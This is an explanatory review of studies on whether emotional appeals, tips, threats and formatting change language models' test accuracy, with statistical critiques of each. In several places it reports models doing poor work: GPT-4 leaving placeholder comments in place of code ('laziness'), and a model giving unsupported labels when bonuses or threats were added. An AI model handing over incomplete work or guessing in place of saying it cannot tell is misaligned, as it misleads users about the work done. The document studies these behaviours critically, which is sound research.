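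Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues tried 12 prompt templates on seven models in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025). When they scored Google's Gemma-2 on a science test by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read Gemma-2's written answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation was half a point. Human checkers largely agreed with the judge. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), based on 140,000 answers from four models, likewise found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether software could extract an answer from the text.

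This criticism applies to the spreads that Sclar and colleagues reported, since they used the same kinds of automatic scoring. Motivational prompts can also appear to work because of how answers are scored. If an offer of a tip leads a model to state its answer in a form the scorer recognises, the score goes up even though the model solves no more problems.

Better scoring doesn't remove all the sensitivity. In a sample that people checked by hand, Hua and colleagues found that the answers to 73 percent of questions were either all right or all wrong across the 12 templates. For the other 27 percent, whether the answer was right depended on the template. Some sensitivity also remains when models reason step by step. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o solved 90 percent of a set of school maths problems this way, but only 70 percent after the researchers added typing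 errors.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *Brittlebench*. They rewrote the questions in six multiple-choice tests in many ways that left the correct answers unchanged. Some versions had typos or paraphrased wording, and others were padded with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. One version added an emotional phrase, so its effect can be compared directly with that of meaningless changes. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, from the unaltered questions.

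| Model | Emotional phrase | Three kinds of paraphrase | Three kinds of padding | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 to +0.1 | −1.9 to +1.5 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | −4.1 | −5.7 to −4.6 | −0.8 to +0.8 | −9.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.8 | −0.5 to −0.2 | −5.4 to −2.0 | −7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.4 | −0.9 to −0.6 | −6.7 to +0.3 | −7.5 |

The emotional phrase didn't improve any of these averages. For Claude Opus 4.5, it had a smaller effect than adding a few spaces, which raised accuracy by 1.5 points. GPT-5's accuracy fell 4.1 points with the emotional phrase, which looks like a real effect compared with the padding results. But paraphrasing the questions lowered its accuracy even more, so the drop may have nothing to do with emotion.

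Some changes lowered scores far more in tests where models wrote their own answers. When Romanou and colleagues split words with spaces in programming tasks, the models copied the stray spaces into their code, which then wouldn't run. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 48 to 2 percent across the changes to words, even though the code's intended logic could survive.

The averages in the table come from a single run of each version, so they include some random variation. GPT-5 was also allowed only a little reasoning. Both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models may be less sensitive to prompt changes. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which format affected GPT-4, but less than it affected GPT-3.5.

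### When an effect needs no motive

Suppose promising a tip raises a model's accuracy by three points, and six out of twenty meaningless rewordings raise it by at least as much. Something other than motivation produces gains of that size fairly often, so a desire for money isn't needed to explain the gain after the tip. If none of several hundred rewordings raised accuracy nearly as much, the sentence about the tip would probably have an effect of its own, but it could still be working as a request for better answers.

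It matters how often rewordings match the effect, not just whether the most extreme one does, because testing more formats finds more extreme results. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17 percent of tasks. With enough formats, almost any effect would fall inside the range.

The comparison also depends on which rewordings are used. In the results from Romanou and colleagues, the emotional phrase affected GPT-5 much more than padding did but slightly less than paraphrasing did. For Claude, its effect was well within the range for padding and just outside the range for paraphrases. When researchers use meaningless rewordings as a control group, an added sentence about a tip is probably best compared with other added sentences.

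Small effects can still be real. Format changes help some tasks and models and hurt others, so their effects tend to cancel out over many tests. If promising a tip raised scores by two points on nearly every task, across many models and phrasings of the offer, chance differences in wording would be a poor explanation, even though a misplaced colon can change the score on a single task by far more. Researchers would then have to find out what those offers had in common.

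Sensitivity to format also doesn't show that a model is insensitive to meaning. T0++ gave good answers to misleading prompts but still did better on average with proper instructions. A student may do worse on a badly printed exam and also work harder when a scholarship depends on it. Similarly, a model could respond both to stray spaces and to something that works like a want, so its response to the spaces isn't evidence for or against the want.

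## Emotional appeals and the attempt to replicate them

*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a method called EmotionPrompt, which adds sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to ordinary task prompts. The paper reported a 115 percent improvement on a set of hard tasks, but most of that figure comes from picking the best results and dividing by a very low starting score. A later attempt to replicate the effect found almost no gain.

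### The eleven sentences

Li and colleagues wrote eleven additions, based on theories of what helps people perform well.

| Label | What it adds to the prompt | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| EP01 | A request for a confidence score from 0 to 1 | Self-monitoring |
| EP02 | "This is very important to my career." | Self-monitoring |
| EP03 | "You'd better be sure." | Self-monitoring, emotion regulation |
| EP04 | "Are you sure?" | Self-monitoring, emotion regulation |
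| EP05 | A suggestion to take another look before giving a final answer | Self-monitoring, emotion regulation |
| EP06 | Requests for a confidence score and reasons, plus the user's career | A combination of EP01 to EP03 |
| EP07 | Advice to believe in one's abilities and aim for excellence | Social cognitive theory, emotion regulation |
| EP08 | Advice to treat challenges as chances to grow | Social cognitive theory |
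| EP09 | Advice to stay focused and dedicated | Social cognitive theory |
| EP10 | Advice to take pride in the work and do one's best | Social cognitive theory |
| EP11 | Advice to stay determined and keep going | Social cognitive theory |

Self-monitoring means adjusting one's behaviour to other people's reactions. In social cognitive theory, people who believe in their own abilities set harder goals and put in more effort. According to emotion regulation theory, seeing a difficulty more positively helps people keep going. Li and colleagues write that emotional appeals can tap a model's "intrinsic motivation".

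Some of the additions aren't very emotional. EP01 only asks for a number. EP06 mentions the user's career, but it also asks for reasons and says that the user values thorough analysis. EP10 tells the model to make an effort. EP02, the sentence about the user's career, is the clearest example of a prompt that states a stake without making a request.

The researchers tested six models: Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, Llama 2, BLOOM, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Twenty-four of the 45 tasks were simple, such as making a word plural or adding two numbers. The other 21 came from BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks chosen to be hard for models at the time. On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert level.

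### How the gain became 115 percent

Li and colleagues added the sentences to prompts written by people and to prompts that a language model wrote using a method called APE. These are the average BIG-Bench scores for the six models, with the gain over the plain prompt in brackets.

| Original prompt | Nothing added | Average of the eleven | Best of the eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 (+4%) | 11.92 (+17%) |
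| Written by a model | 2.39 | 5.20 (+118%) | 7.47 (+213%) |

The two best-sentence gains, 17 and 213 percent, average 115 percent. The same calculation for the simpler tasks gives 8.00 percent, the other gain reported in Li and colleagues' abstract, so both numbers almost certainly come from this calculation.

The 213 percent rise is about five points on a 100-point scale, and the percentage is large because the starting score was close to random guessing. About three quarters of the rise came from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which did far worse with the machine-written prompts than with the human-written ones. With the machine-written prompts, the best added sentences raised their scores from 5.1 to 18.0 and from 6.7 to 16.8, still below the 20.1 and 22.7 they scored with the human-written prompts and nothing added. The added sentences may therefore have partly repaired bad prompts.

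Picking the best sentence for each result would produce a gain even if none of the sentences worked. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting any question right, and a researcher tests eleven useless sentences on 100 questions each. Each measured accuracy will typically miss 50 percent by about five points, because √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. The highest of eleven independent results is on average about 1.59 standard deviations above the true value:

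expected best ≈ 50 + 1.59 × 5 ≈ 58 percent

The average of all eleven prompts stays near 50, but the highest-scoring one seems to improve accuracy by 8 points, or 16 percent in relative terms. It will also beat the plain prompt about eleven times out of twelve, since each of the twelve prompts is equally likely to score highest.

In practice, chance differences are usually smaller than this, because a model tends to get the same questions right each time. But picking the best sentence also picks up real effects of wording that have nothing to do with emotion. Sclar and colleagues found a median gap of 7.5 points between the best and worst of ten meaningless formats, so one of eleven neutral sentences would also come out ahead. A fairer test would choose the best sentence on one set of questions and measure its effect on another. The winners in this experiment don't look very stable. The career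 sentence was the best on the simple tasks but did poorly on BIG-Bench, where EP06 came first.

Li and colleagues also asked 106 people to rate GPT-4's answers to 30 questions. The answers to emotional prompts scored 10.9 percent better on average for quality, truthfulness and responsibility. But the raters saw only one answer per prompt for each question, and having many raters doesn't make up for having few answers. In one of the two cases where the emotional prompt did worse, its answer used firmer words, such as "completely". The researchers suggest that phrases like "You'd better be sure" may have caused the firmer wording.

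They also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out false answers. ChatGPT's answers became more truthful and more informative on average. With the plain prompt, 77 percent of Vicuna's answers were true and 32 percent were informative. When the prompt suggested taking another look, all of Vicuna's answers counted as true and none as informative. A model can avoid saying anything false by saying very little, so a higher truthfulness score needn't mean better answers.

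### The replication

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, recalculated the gains from the published scores, using the average across the emotional sentences instead of the best one. They got 4.42 percent on BIG-Bench and 2.58 percent overall. These figures match the scores for human-written prompts alone and leave out the machine-written prompts, where even the average sentence more than doubled a very low score.

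Vaugrante and colleagues then ran their own test in June 2024. They picked 150 questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks and checked all 750 by hand, because many benchmark questions contain errors. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. Each question appeared once without an appeal and once with one drawn at random from the original list. The researchers left out "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to it instead of doing the task.

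The appeals raised accuracy by 1 percent, with a p-value of .74. If the appeals did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 74 percent of the time. The result contradicts the headline figure of 115 percent, but it fits the original data quite well. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the average appeal had also raised scores by only about one point with human-written prompts.

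The replication can't rule out small effects. For one model on one benchmark, with 150 questions and an accuracy of around 80 percent, a difference has to reach about nine points to be statistically significant. The largest gain, 8.7 points for the smaller Llama 3 model on common-sense questions, was not significant. The combined results would probably reveal a general gain of three points, but could easily miss a gain of one. Because the appeals were drawn at random, each also appeared with only about 75 of the 750 questions, so one effective sentence could go undetected among nine useless ones. Researchers at the Wharton School later tested the career sentence separately.

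More surprisingly, "Let's think step by step" didn't help either. An earlier study had reported an average improvement of about 36 percent from this instruction, but Vaugrante and colleagues found none. This may be because newer models already reason without being told to. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without the instruction and 931 with it, but its accuracy barely changed. Unprompted reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 often didn't do it and still showed no significant gain. The questions also differed from those in the earlier study, and many may have been too easy for the newer models to leave much room for improvement.

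If the test missed a real benefit of step-by-step reasoning, it could also have missed a benefit of emotional appeals. But it did detect a significant improvement in both Llama 3 models when the prompt repeated the question. The replication is therefore good evidence against a large, general benefit from emotional appeals in the models of 2024. It is weaker evidence about the models of 2023, since only GPT-3.5 was in both studies.

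### Encouragement, criticism and good cheer

*NegativePrompt* (2024) reported that ten negative sentences also improved performance on 45 tasks, although the kind of emotion should matter if emotional appeals motivate models. *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared positive and negative appeals more directly, using six encouraging, six provocative and six critical sentences on matching subjects. One encouraging sentence thanked the model for its correct answer, the provocative version was "Show me the right answer", and the critical version threatened anger at further mistakes.

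All three tones raised the average scores of GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna on nine hard tasks, and the best tone differed between models. GPT-3.5 went from 56.6 percent to 60.0 with encouragement, 58.4 with provocation and 58.5 with criticism. Each tone's score is an average over its sentences, which avoids the main problem with the 115 percent figure. Chen and colleagues suggest that challenge or competition can motivate the model.

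But much of the improvement came from a single task, tracking seven objects as people swap them. Without that task, GPT-3.5 gained about 2 points from encouragement and almost nothing from criticism, and lost about half a point with provocation. On the same task, LLaMA 2 scored 2.4 percent with the plain prompt, well below the 14 percent expected from guessing among seven options. The added sentences raised its score to between 12 and 15 percent, which is roughly chance. It seems more likely that the model started to give usable answers than that it tried harder to track the objects.

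The experiment also had no neutral sentences for comparison. If encouragement, provocation and criticism all help, the benefit may come from adding almost any sentence, or from mentioning correct answers. Some provocative sentences also led to off-topic responses. When challenged to show that it was the best assistant, GPT-3.5 often output only claims of its superiority instead of answering an easy question.

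*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that joyful and encouraging wording raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 percent, while angry or insecure wording made almost no difference. However, accuracy without emotional wording varied from 89 to 93 percent between comparisons, a larger difference than any of the effects. Patel and colleagues didn't test for statistical significance and say that the small differences may not be meaningful.

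They also report that positive wording made the model more sycophantic. They had GPT-4o mini respond to arguments, maths solutions and poems with and without emotional wording, then judge which response was more positive. With machine-written encouragement, it picked the response to the emotional prompt 73 percent of the time for maths and about 60 percent for arguments and poems. With encouragement written by people, the figure was below 50 percent for maths and poems. A more positive response to a cheerful message may be matching the user's tone rather than flattering them. The same model also wrote most of the emotional wording, produced the responses and judged them, so its biases could have affected every step.

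Results on politeness have been just as unstable. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 questions and got 84.8 percent with very rude prompts and 80.8 percent with very polite ones. They repeated the test in a longer 2026 paper of the same name, and the gap shrank to 0.4 points (82.6 against 82.2 percent). On 570 other questions, the gap was 0.2 points (81.2 against 81.0 percent). Some models did react strongly to tone, though not as a theory of encouragement would predict. Extravagant praise lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from 71 to 61 percent.

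*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* is the broadest of these tests. It put short expressions of six emotions before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero, and stronger wording had little further effect. Results varied most on questions about social situations, where emotion is more relevant to the task. On school maths problems, rewording the question lowered accuracy more than adding an emotion did. DeepSeek scored 95.0 percent on the plain questions, between 94.6 and 95.4 percent with each of the six emotions added, and between 88 and 93 percent on reworded versions.

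The researchers also trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. They trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another, which avoids the selection problem in EmotionPrompt. The program gave modest gains that were more consistent than those from any fixed emotion. But it could choose only among emotional sentences, so it may have learned to use differences in wording that neutral sentences would also provide.

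### Whether models understand the appeal

Li and colleagues claim in their title that language models "understand" emotional stimuli. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) still cites their work as showing that models have emotional intelligence. But a higher score after an emotional sentence shows only that the sentence changed the output. In Webson and Pavlick's experiments, a remark about fish stock also improved results, which doesn't show that the models understood cooking.

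To explain why their method worked, Li and colleagues measured how strongly each word in the prompt influenced Flan-T5-Large when it labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Words such as "confidence" and "success" had a large influence, but the measurement doesn't show what effect they had. Positive words might also affect this task simply because they are positive. Flan-T5-Large was a poor choice for explaining an improvement, because emotional sentences lowered its scores on average when its prompts contained no solved examples. Its scores fell from 25.3 to 22.9 on the simple tasks and from 4.7 to 2.6 on BIG-Bench.

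A better test would compare an emotional sentence with a neutral one of the same length, or with the same words in scrambled order, to check whether the effect depends on the sentence's meaning. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scrambled message in this way, with models stuck because a tool has broken.

Better evidence that models respond to emotional meaning comes from a case where accuracy fell. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added sad, angry, happy or desperate messages to 1,664 questions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by 11 points on school maths but fell from 43 to 29 percent on medical reasoning. Sometimes the model directed the user to crisis support instead of answering the medical question, which is wrong on the test but recognisable as a response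 to a person in distress.

So models may well process the meaning of an emotional appeal, and the internal emotion representations that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude also suggest this. But that doesn't mean the appeal makes a model reason better. Li and colleagues note that their result conflicts with psychological research, in which emotional appeals can change people's attitudes and behaviour but don't simply improve their reasoning. Even a model that understood the career sentence exactly as a person does might therefore solve no more problems because of it.

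## A "lazy" GPT-4, tips and threats

On 24 November 2023, a Reddit user described asking ChatGPT to fill in a data file with many products. ChatGPT entered one and suggested the user add the rest. Similar complaints about GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, spread over the following weeks, and people began calling it lazy. OpenAI replied that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and that the change "certainly isn't intentional", according to Creative Collaboration's *As ChatGPT gets "lazy," people test "winter break hypothesis" as the cause* (2023).

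One user, Mike Swoopskee, wondered whether GPT-4 had learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects. This "winter break hypothesis" was at least possible, because OpenAI gives ChatGPT the current date in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message.

The hypothesis is a distributional explanation. It requires only that people write shorter or less thorough text in December, so that a December date makes such text more probable. It could also be made into a character explanation, in which the model writes as an office worker would just before the holidays. Under either explanation, GPT-4 needn't want time off, and changing the date in the prompt should change its answers.

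### The December test

The developer Rob Lynch tried this with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had introduced that November. He used one coding task and two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December, and collected 477 answers with each. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086, a difference of 5 percent. In the post, which Willison quotes, Lynch reported a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ from a t-test, a standard way to compare two averages. If the month made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about once in four million tries.

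Lynch's post didn't say how much the answers varied, but the p-value implies it. It corresponds to a difference about 5.2 times its standard error, so:

standard error ≈ 212 / 5.2 ≈ 41 characters

standard deviation ≈ 41 / √(2/477) ≈ 630 characters

effect size d ≈ 212 / 630 ≈ 0.34

Single answers therefore typically differed from the average by about 15 percent, three times the difference between the May and December averages. A randomly chosen May answer would be longer than a randomly chosen December answer only about 59 percent of the time. A user would hardly notice that, so even if Lynch's result is right, it doesn't explain why ChatGPT left a file nearly empty.

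Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, couldn't reproduce the result. He also objected that the t-test formally assumes a normal distribution (a bell curve), which the answer lengths didn't follow. He then ran a test suited to such data and still found no difference, according to *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023).

The objection about normality is weaker than it sounds. A t-test compares averages, and the average length of 477 answers closely follows a bell curve even when the individual lengths don't, unless a few answers are enormously long. Moderate skew wouldn't produce a p-value of one in four million. The failed retest is a more serious problem for Lynch's result, if Arawjo collected enough answers.

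Arawjo's post, as Science Times quotes it, gives the sample as "N=240", which could mean 240 answers per month or 120. The chance of a significant result with n answers per month is roughly

Φ(d × √(n/2) − 1.96)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The table also includes an effect half as large as Lynch's, because people tend to post their most striking results, which often overstate the true effect.

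| Answers per month | Chance of detecting Lynch's effect | Chance of detecting half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 57% | 19% |
| 120 | 74% | 26% |
| 240 | 96% | 45% |

If Arawjo had 240 answers per month, the retest would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as Lynch's. With 120, it would have missed an effect of that size about a quarter of the time. It could not have ruled out an effect half as large in either case. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* mentions an unnamed user's attempt with 80 answers per month, which gave a p-value of about .089. That sample had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting Lynch's effect, so the result hardly counts against it.

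Even a reliable difference between May and December wouldn't show that the model had learned about holidays, since meaningless changes of wording can also change a model's output. A better test would include all twelve months and several tasks, and would check whether the shorter programs had left anything out, because concise code can be complete. The holiday hypothesis predicts unusually short answers in December, and perhaps in August, with little difference among the other months.

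The complaints have other possible causes. OpenAI's statement suggests it updated GPT-4 around 11 November, about two weeks before the Reddit post. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* pointed out that shorter answers save OpenAI money, and that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had already seen GPT-4's abilities change substantially within three months. Someone had also called GPT-4 lazy in June. The model may always have given some incomplete answers by chance, and people may have started to notice them once laziness became a topic.

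### What reduced the laziness

The makers of Aider, a tool for programming with language models, measured laziness more directly than Lynch did. They compiled 89 tasks in which GPT-4 had to move code within a large file, and counted how often it left out code and wrote a comment such as "…add logic here…" instead. In *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 20 percent of the tasks and wrote lazy comments on 12 of the 89.

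Aider then had the model write its changes as unified diffs, a common format that marks each line to remove or add. The success rate rose from 20 to 61 percent, and lazy comments appeared on only 4 tasks. The post suggests that the format makes GPT-4 write as if a program will read the result, and programs can't handle gaps. This distributional explanation is plausible, but GPT-4 Turbo failed about 71 tasks before the change, at most 12 of them with lazy comments. Much of the improvement probably came from fewer errors of other kinds, such as edits that the software couldn't apply.

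Scores fell with both formats when the prompt included emotional appeals saying that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and had a trauma about truncated code. The problem predated November. The June version of GPT-4 had succeeded on 26 percent of the tasks with the old format, although 28 percent of the files were too long for it to handle.

In January 2024, OpenAI released another version of GPT-4 Turbo, "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'" (*New embedding models and API updates*, 2024). In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 should now be less lazy (Fortune, 2024). On Aider's tasks, the new version did better than its predecessor with the old format and worse with unified diffs. Aider concluded that the new version was lazier overall (*The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*). An underlying trait of laziness should show up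 in both formats, so the reversed ranking suggests that the word covers several different problems.

### Tips from nothing to $1,000

thebes ran the tip experiment in the same few weeks. It grew out of a joke about ChatGPT requesting a tip for checking code, according to eDiscovery Today's *GPT-4 is Getting Lazier* (2023). Answer length rose with the tip offered. Search Engine Journal reported that, compared with the plain prompt, answers were 2 percent shorter when thebes refused a tip, 6 percent longer for $20 and 11 percent longer for $200.

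But with only five answers per prompt, chance alone could produce such gaps. If thebes's answers varied as much as Lynch's, two averages would typically differ by about 9.5 percent. The four averages were in the order you would expect if money mattered, which would happen by chance one time in 24. That is slight evidence for an effect, and even weaker because the post might never have spread if the averages had been in a different order.

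Max Woolf objected on the blog minimaxir in 2024 that a longer answer isn't necessarily a better one. Woolf looked for a task with an exact target and told GPT-3.5 to write stories of exactly 200 characters, generating 100 stories for each incentive. The rewards included $500, $100,000, Taylor Swift tickets, world peace and a proud mother. The penalties included fines, death, and death written in capital letters.

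Woolf scored each incentive by its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the 200-character target. Among the rewards, world peace had the lowest error, and the mother's pride had a high one. But this score depends heavily on a few stories that are far from the target length. In a group of 100 stories, a single 1,000-character story adds 800² / 100 = 6,400 to the average, as much as if every story had missed the target by 80 characters. Most of the incentives didn't differ significantly from the plain prompt, and Woolf noted that picking out the few that did would be "p-hacking", or searching through results until something looks significant.

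In another experiment, Woolf paired each of nine rewards, or no reward, with each of nine penalties, or no penalty, to make 100 prompts for a newspaper-style article. GPT-4 wrote one article per prompt and also rated the articles. The best score, 95 out of 100, went to the prompt that combined the promise of a proud mother with the threat of being fired, both of which had done poorly in the story test. One of the highest-rated articles came from a prompt with no incentive at all. Woolf called the results inconclusive but kept "a strong hunch" that tips work. The incentives for both tasks also repeated that the response had to follow all constraints, so even a clear improvement could have come from that reminder.

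Salinas and Morstatter varied the size of the tip more systematically. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on eleven kinds of task, such as judging whether a comment is toxic. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a rephrased prompt for comparison.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
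| Refusal to tip | 35.3 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| $1 tip | 52.0 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| $10 tip | 52.6 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| $100 tip | 50.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 78.2 |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |
| Command instead of question | 49.4 | 54.4 | 64.3 | 78.3 |

Offering the smallest model a one-dollar tip raised its accuracy by 10 points, but turning the question into a command raised it by nearly 8, so the gain may not show that tips work. The tip offers also asked for "a perfect response", while the refusal to tip didn't, which is the same flaw as in thebes's test.

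Comparing the four offers with each other avoids that flaw, because they differ only in the amount. Raising the tip from $1 to $1,000 lowered accuracy by 4.2, 5.9 and 5.2 points for the three Llama models and by 0.1 points for ChatGPT. If tips worked by motivating the models, a larger tip should have raised accuracy. A $1,000 tip for labelling a comment may be too large to believe, but disbelief should only cancel the benefit of the offer. The two larger Llama models did worse with the $1,000 offer than with no offer at all, which looks more like distraction.

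### The Wharton study of threats and rewards

Google co-founder Sergey Brin made the best-known endorsement of threatening models. In a live interview for the podcast *All-In*, he said that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", for instance with physical violence, according to The Singju Post's transcript.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this claim and several kinds of reward in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*. They compared a plain prompt with eight versions that each added text to it.

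| Label | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Email | A message between two colleagues, saying that the model faces shutdown and replacement unless it answers correctly in all 100 trials |
| Career | "This is very important to my career!" |
| Puppy | "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" |
| Mother's cancer | A story in which the model is an expert who needs money for a mother's treatment, must pose as an AI, and will earn $1 billion for good work |
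| HR | A threat to report the model to HR for a wrong answer |
| Punch | A threat to punch the model for a wrong answer |
| $1,000 | A tip for a correct answer |
| $1 trillion | The same offer with a larger tip |

The five models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. Only o4-mini reasons at length before answering. The questions came from two hard multiple-choice tests. There were 198 science questions, the same ones Meincke and colleagues used in their earlier study of politeness, and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, which had ten options each. Each model answered every question 25 times with every prompt, for about 335,000 answers in all.

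On average, the threats and rewards made almost no difference. Even the statistically significant effects on the science questions were small. The career sentence, for example, changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by 4 points, apparently for the better (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.5), but Meincke and colleagues found nothing comparable across the other models. The result agrees with Vaugrante and colleagues' failed replication of EmotionPrompt, and this time every question appeared with the career sentence.

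Meincke and colleagues compared eight additions with the plain prompt on five models and two tests, for a total of 80 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about four would be significant by chance, and they found 15. The probability of 15 or more would be about one in 100,000 if the comparisons were independent, but all eight additions for a given model and test are compared with the same plain prompt. If the model happens to score unusually low with that prompt, all eight additions will look helpful.

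The 15 results are also very unevenly spread.

| Models | Comparisons | Expected by chance | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 0.8 | 9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16 | 0.8 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini together | 48 | 2.4 | 1 |

Chance is enough to explain the single result among the three OpenAI models, but it explains the Gemini results poorly, even allowing for the shared plain prompts. Some of the additions probably did affect the two Gemini models.

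But an effect can be real without being motivational. The email sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on the engineering questions. It also lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the science questions, though by less. When Meincke and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models were often responding to the email instead of the question. Somebody who saw only the scores might have concluded that the threat of shutdown frightened the models.

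The largest improvement was almost 10 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions with the story about the mother's cancer. Besides the reward, the story includes a description of the model as an expert, an instruction to finish the task fully, and a predecessor killed for not checking its work, so it also combines a role with an instruction to make an effort. The offer of a trillion dollars, a thousand times the reward in the story, brought no notable improvement, so something else in the story probably helped this model. None of the other four models improved notably with the story, and Meincke and colleagues call the effect a quirk of one model.

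They also report that the additions raised accuracy on single questions by up to 36 points and lowered it by up to 35, and warn that nobody can predict which questions will benefit. Much of this could be chance. With 25 answers per prompt, a gain of 36 points means nine more correct answers. If a model gets a question right half the time whatever the prompt, two sets of 25 answers will differ by at least nine about once in 65 comparisons. The study contains 298 × 8 × 5 = 11,920 comparisons between a plain and an altered question. If a tenth of them involved such questions, chance alone would produce about 18 swings of at least nine answers. The largest swings are therefore evidence that threats suit some questions and tips suit others only if the same questions swing again in a fresh set of answers.

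### Threats and rewards with newer models

All five models in the Wharton study are now old. The puzzle experiment by Belotti and colleagues included newer ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from early 2026. It also isolated the effect of money well. Every prompt included a request to solve the task as accurately as possible, and the only difference was whether this was followed by a promise of $0.50 per correct answer or a statement that there was no bonus. Average accuracy was 68.6 percent with the bonus and 68.1 percent without it. Some of the paper's p-values are greater than 1, which is impossible, but the averages are clear enough without them.

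With 3,680 answers per condition, the experiment could still have missed a gain of about a point. The researchers also marked an answer wrong if it and the model's reasoning together exceeded 2,048 tokens, so a model had little room to do better by reasoning for longer. Half a dollar may also be the wrong thing to offer a language model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) explores this possibility using outcomes that models themselves prefer.

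Threats have had larger effects, mostly harmful ones. Dobariya and Kumar added openings such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you" to 570 general-knowledge questions. Accuracy fell from 82.4 to 71.2 percent for GPT-5-nano, from 70.9 to 64.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and from 81.3 to 79.3 percent for GPT-4o, but rose from 89.4 to 90.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four changes were statistically significant. For every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, however, the test compared ten runs of the same questions, so it shows that the change was stable for these questions but not that it would occur on other questions.

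Brin's claim about "all models" therefore fails for three of the four. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is weak support for it, because that model also scored slightly higher with polite, rude and flattering openings than with none. The threats were mixed with insults such as "the worst of all scumbags", so the falls in accuracy might not be due to the threats. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so GPT-4o, for instance, couldn't work through a question before answering.

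A November 2026 experiment shows that stakes can change how recent models behave without improving their work. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna label facts about people in short texts. The people had the same names as 995 celebrities. When a text didn't mention the person's job, for example, the only correct label was "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes gave the celebrity's job.

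Wang and Song then added either a threat or a reward to the instructions. Warning that experts would check the labels and remove inaccurate annotators from the project raised the rate of these unsupported labels by 8.7 points. Offering a bonus for every specific label raised it by 12.4 points. The bonus's effect is easy to explain without a desire for money, because the offer shows which answers the user prefers. But the threat penalized only inaccuracy, and it still led to more errors. The model may have been acting like a nervous employee who would rather guess than leave a blank. It may also have taken the mention of expert labels as a sign that each question had a definite answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

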